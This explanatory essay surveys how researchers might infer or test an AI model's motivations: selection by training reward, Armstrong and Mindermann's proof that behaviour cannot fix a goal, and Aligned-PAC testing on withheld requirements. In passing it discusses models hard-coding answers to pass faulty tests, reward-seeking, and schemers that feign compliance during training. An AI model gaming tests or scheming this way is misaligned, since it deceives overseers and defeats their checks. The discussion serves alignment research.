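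Training can also raise reward by changing a model's beliefs without changing its motivation. Suppose a well-meaning model loses reward because it won't hard-code an answer to pass a faulty test. Training might make it want to pass tests by any means, or believe that its developers want hard-coded answers. Both changes would earn the same reward, and they would lead to different behaviour only if the developers later convinced the model that they didn't want hard-coded answers.

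Training also does not reach the highest possible reward. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) divide the shortfall into three parts: the network cannot represent the ideal function exactly, the data are finite, and the optimiser stops before finding the best available weights. They conclude that a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its objective. This conclusion is true but weak, because an image classifier meets it by misclassifying a single photograph, and we learn nothing about goals from that mistake. It does mean that a motivation can survive training without earning the most reward. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore suggest treating a forecast as a draw from the posterior, which combines the prior with the effect of selection, rather than simply picking the motivation that selection favours most.

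### Reflection and other omissions

Oliver Habryka objected in the post's discussion that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, which he expects to be a main influence on the motivations of powerful AIs. A model that thinks about its own aims might revise them in ways that no reward selected. Mallen agreed in a May 2026 clarification that reflection and deliberation might even be the dominant cause. He also expects cultural processes to matter once AI systems can share memories and work coherently for long periods, much as culture explains many human motivations that natural selection does not. If so, a forecast of a model's motivations at the end of training could go out of date during deployment.

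The framework can also describe any behaviour. One can always say that a model has a separate motivation in each situation to produce the output it produces there. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge this and think it is useful, because it lets them treat goals and habits alike. But it also means that the framework excludes nothing until someone supplies a prior that makes some collections of motivations less likely than others.

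Researchers can rely less on the prior by creating situations in which two possible motivations would lead to different behaviour. For example, a model may want either a good result or the grader's approval, and these lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what was intended. To distinguish them, Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tunes models on synthetic documents that change their beliefs about what the grader rewards. If a model's behaviour follows the new belief, that is evidence that it was seeking reward. It is weaker evidence about why the model sought reward, because a schemer that thinks it is in training also has a reason to do what the grader rewards.

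### Complete behaviour does not fix a goal

If researchers could observe an agent in every possible situation, including mazes with doors of every colour, they would learn whether it goes to doors or to red things. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even all these observations would not determine the agent's goal. They study how a machine could learn human preferences by watching people, but their proof applies to any agent.

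They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The resulting behaviour is a policy π, so

p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. An agent that always walks to the nearest door could therefore have any of these combinations, among others:

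| Goal | Planner |
| --- | --- |
| Reach doors | Choose the best action |
| Avoid doors | Choose the worst action |
| No goal | Walk to doors regardless |
| Do exactly what this policy does | Choose the best action |

All four predict the same behaviour in every maze, so no further observation could distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a simplicity prior, the usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem, doesn't work here. Turning the first combination into the second takes only two changes of sign, which adds a few bits in any reasonable programming language. The combination with no goal is at most slightly more complex than the simplest combination, because any program that specifies a goal and a planner already contains everything needed to compute the policy, and a little more code can turn that policy into a reflex. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't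 help, because the reflex runs about as fast as the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the combination a sensible person would pick for a human being is much more complex than these. It would have to specify human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This conjecture is the weakest part of their argument, because a description can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. Reasoning like theirs would seem to show that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics either, because one could write the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and add laws that do nothing. But these objections don't address the sign-reversed combination.

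The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of an agent's behavior until its planner changes, because all the combinations of planner and goal predict the same behavior. If developers give the door-seeking agent a better planner and its goal stays the same, it will reach doors faster if it wanted to reach them, but will move away from them if it wanted to avoid them and had been choosing badly.

Developers who try to work out what people want, so that they can train an AI to provide it, need assumptions about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about regret, which is the value lost by not following the best policy. Whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Without those assumptions, developers cannot rule out that reward function from people's behaviour.

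### Adding assumptions

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small set would let a machine infer the rest from data.

Researchers in this field often assume that people choose an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they choose better actions more often. This assumption rules out the agent that wants to avoid doors but always walks to one. But people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, and a method that relies on this assumption can treat a repeated mistake as a preference.

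However, the assumption need not be exactly right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) accept that no simple model fully captures how human preferences lead to behaviour. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions that researchers can try to check. These conditions specify how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward function becomes faulty.

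Looking inside the agent can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. If she wants his money, she may estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call because it is above a half. If she wants to flatter him by letting him win, she may estimate that chance from his behaviour and call because it is below a half. Her action is the same in both cases, but the algorithms behind it differ.

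Anyone who could read Alice's algorithm would know which she wanted, provided the variables meant what their names suggested. Developers can read every weight in a neural network, but the weights are unlabeled, so developers first have to work out what the network's internal activity represents.

### Testing on requirements withheld from training

In *Alignment via Generalization* (October 2026), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua test whether a model meets requirements that its developers withheld from training, rather than trying to identify the model's goal. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, extends "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of learning from random examples.

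Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua explain why each requirement needs its own threshold. Their example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. A small improvement on wide, empty roads can lower the car's average loss even if the car has become worse at avoiding rare hazards. With separate thresholds, the car gets no credit for imitating people more closely than required, so better imitation cannot make up for failing the hazard requirement.

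They score a violation as the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold, or as zero if it doesn't. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average violation over all the requirements that developers might draw, minus the average over the training requirements. To estimate it, developers draw N fresh requirements and test the model on k examples of each. They then do the same with N draws from the training requirements and subtract. For an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

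N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε

both rounded up. For an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, N is 8 × ln(80) / 0.01, which rounds up to 3,506 fresh requirements, and k is 10. The total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

Half of the permitted error covers chance in which requirements the developers draw, and the other half covers a bias from using few examples per requirement. For example, suppose a model's loss on a requirement is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is ½. The model meets the requirement exactly, but its average loss on a sample of 10 examples will often be above ½ by chance. Samples with an average below ½ count as zero violation, so they can't offset those above it, and the measured violation averages 1/80.

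An error of 0.1 is also quite large on this scale, since a model that exceeded every threshold by 0.3 would have an average violation of only 0.09. Reducing the permitted error to 0.01 raises the number of requirements to about 350,000 and the number of examples to about 70 million. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a better estimator, for which the number of examples required grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and prove that no method can improve on that rate in general.

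Developers who only want to know whether a model passes can use a smaller test. They accept the model only if its average loss is within the threshold on every requirement they draw. With 60 requirements and 35 examples of each (2,100 in total), a model that violates more than 10 per cent of requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. However, a good model may fail if its true loss is close to a threshold.

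All these guarantees assume that the fresh requirements are drawn independently from a distribution the developers chose. "Unseen" requirements are new to the model, but not necessarily of a kind nobody thought of. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but point out that the agent might share blind spots with the model under test.

They also offer a training method that repeatedly trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements the model fails, and finally picks at random among all the trained models. Their theorem guarantees that this combination of models meets the training requirements if one model could meet them all with room to spare and each round of training comes close enough to the best possible result. With 100 requirements and a remaining margin of 0.1, the simplest version of the guarantee requires about 24,000 rounds, each training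 a model, for 95 per cent confidence. Except in restricted cases, such as a finite family of possible models, it is still an open question how many training requirements a model must meet before it can be expected to meet new ones.

The test applies to a model that developers stopped changing before they drew the fresh requirements. If they change the model after seeing the results, they need new requirements for the next test, or an analysis that accounts for the change. Otherwise the test becomes another source of selection, because developers can keep changing the model until it passes.
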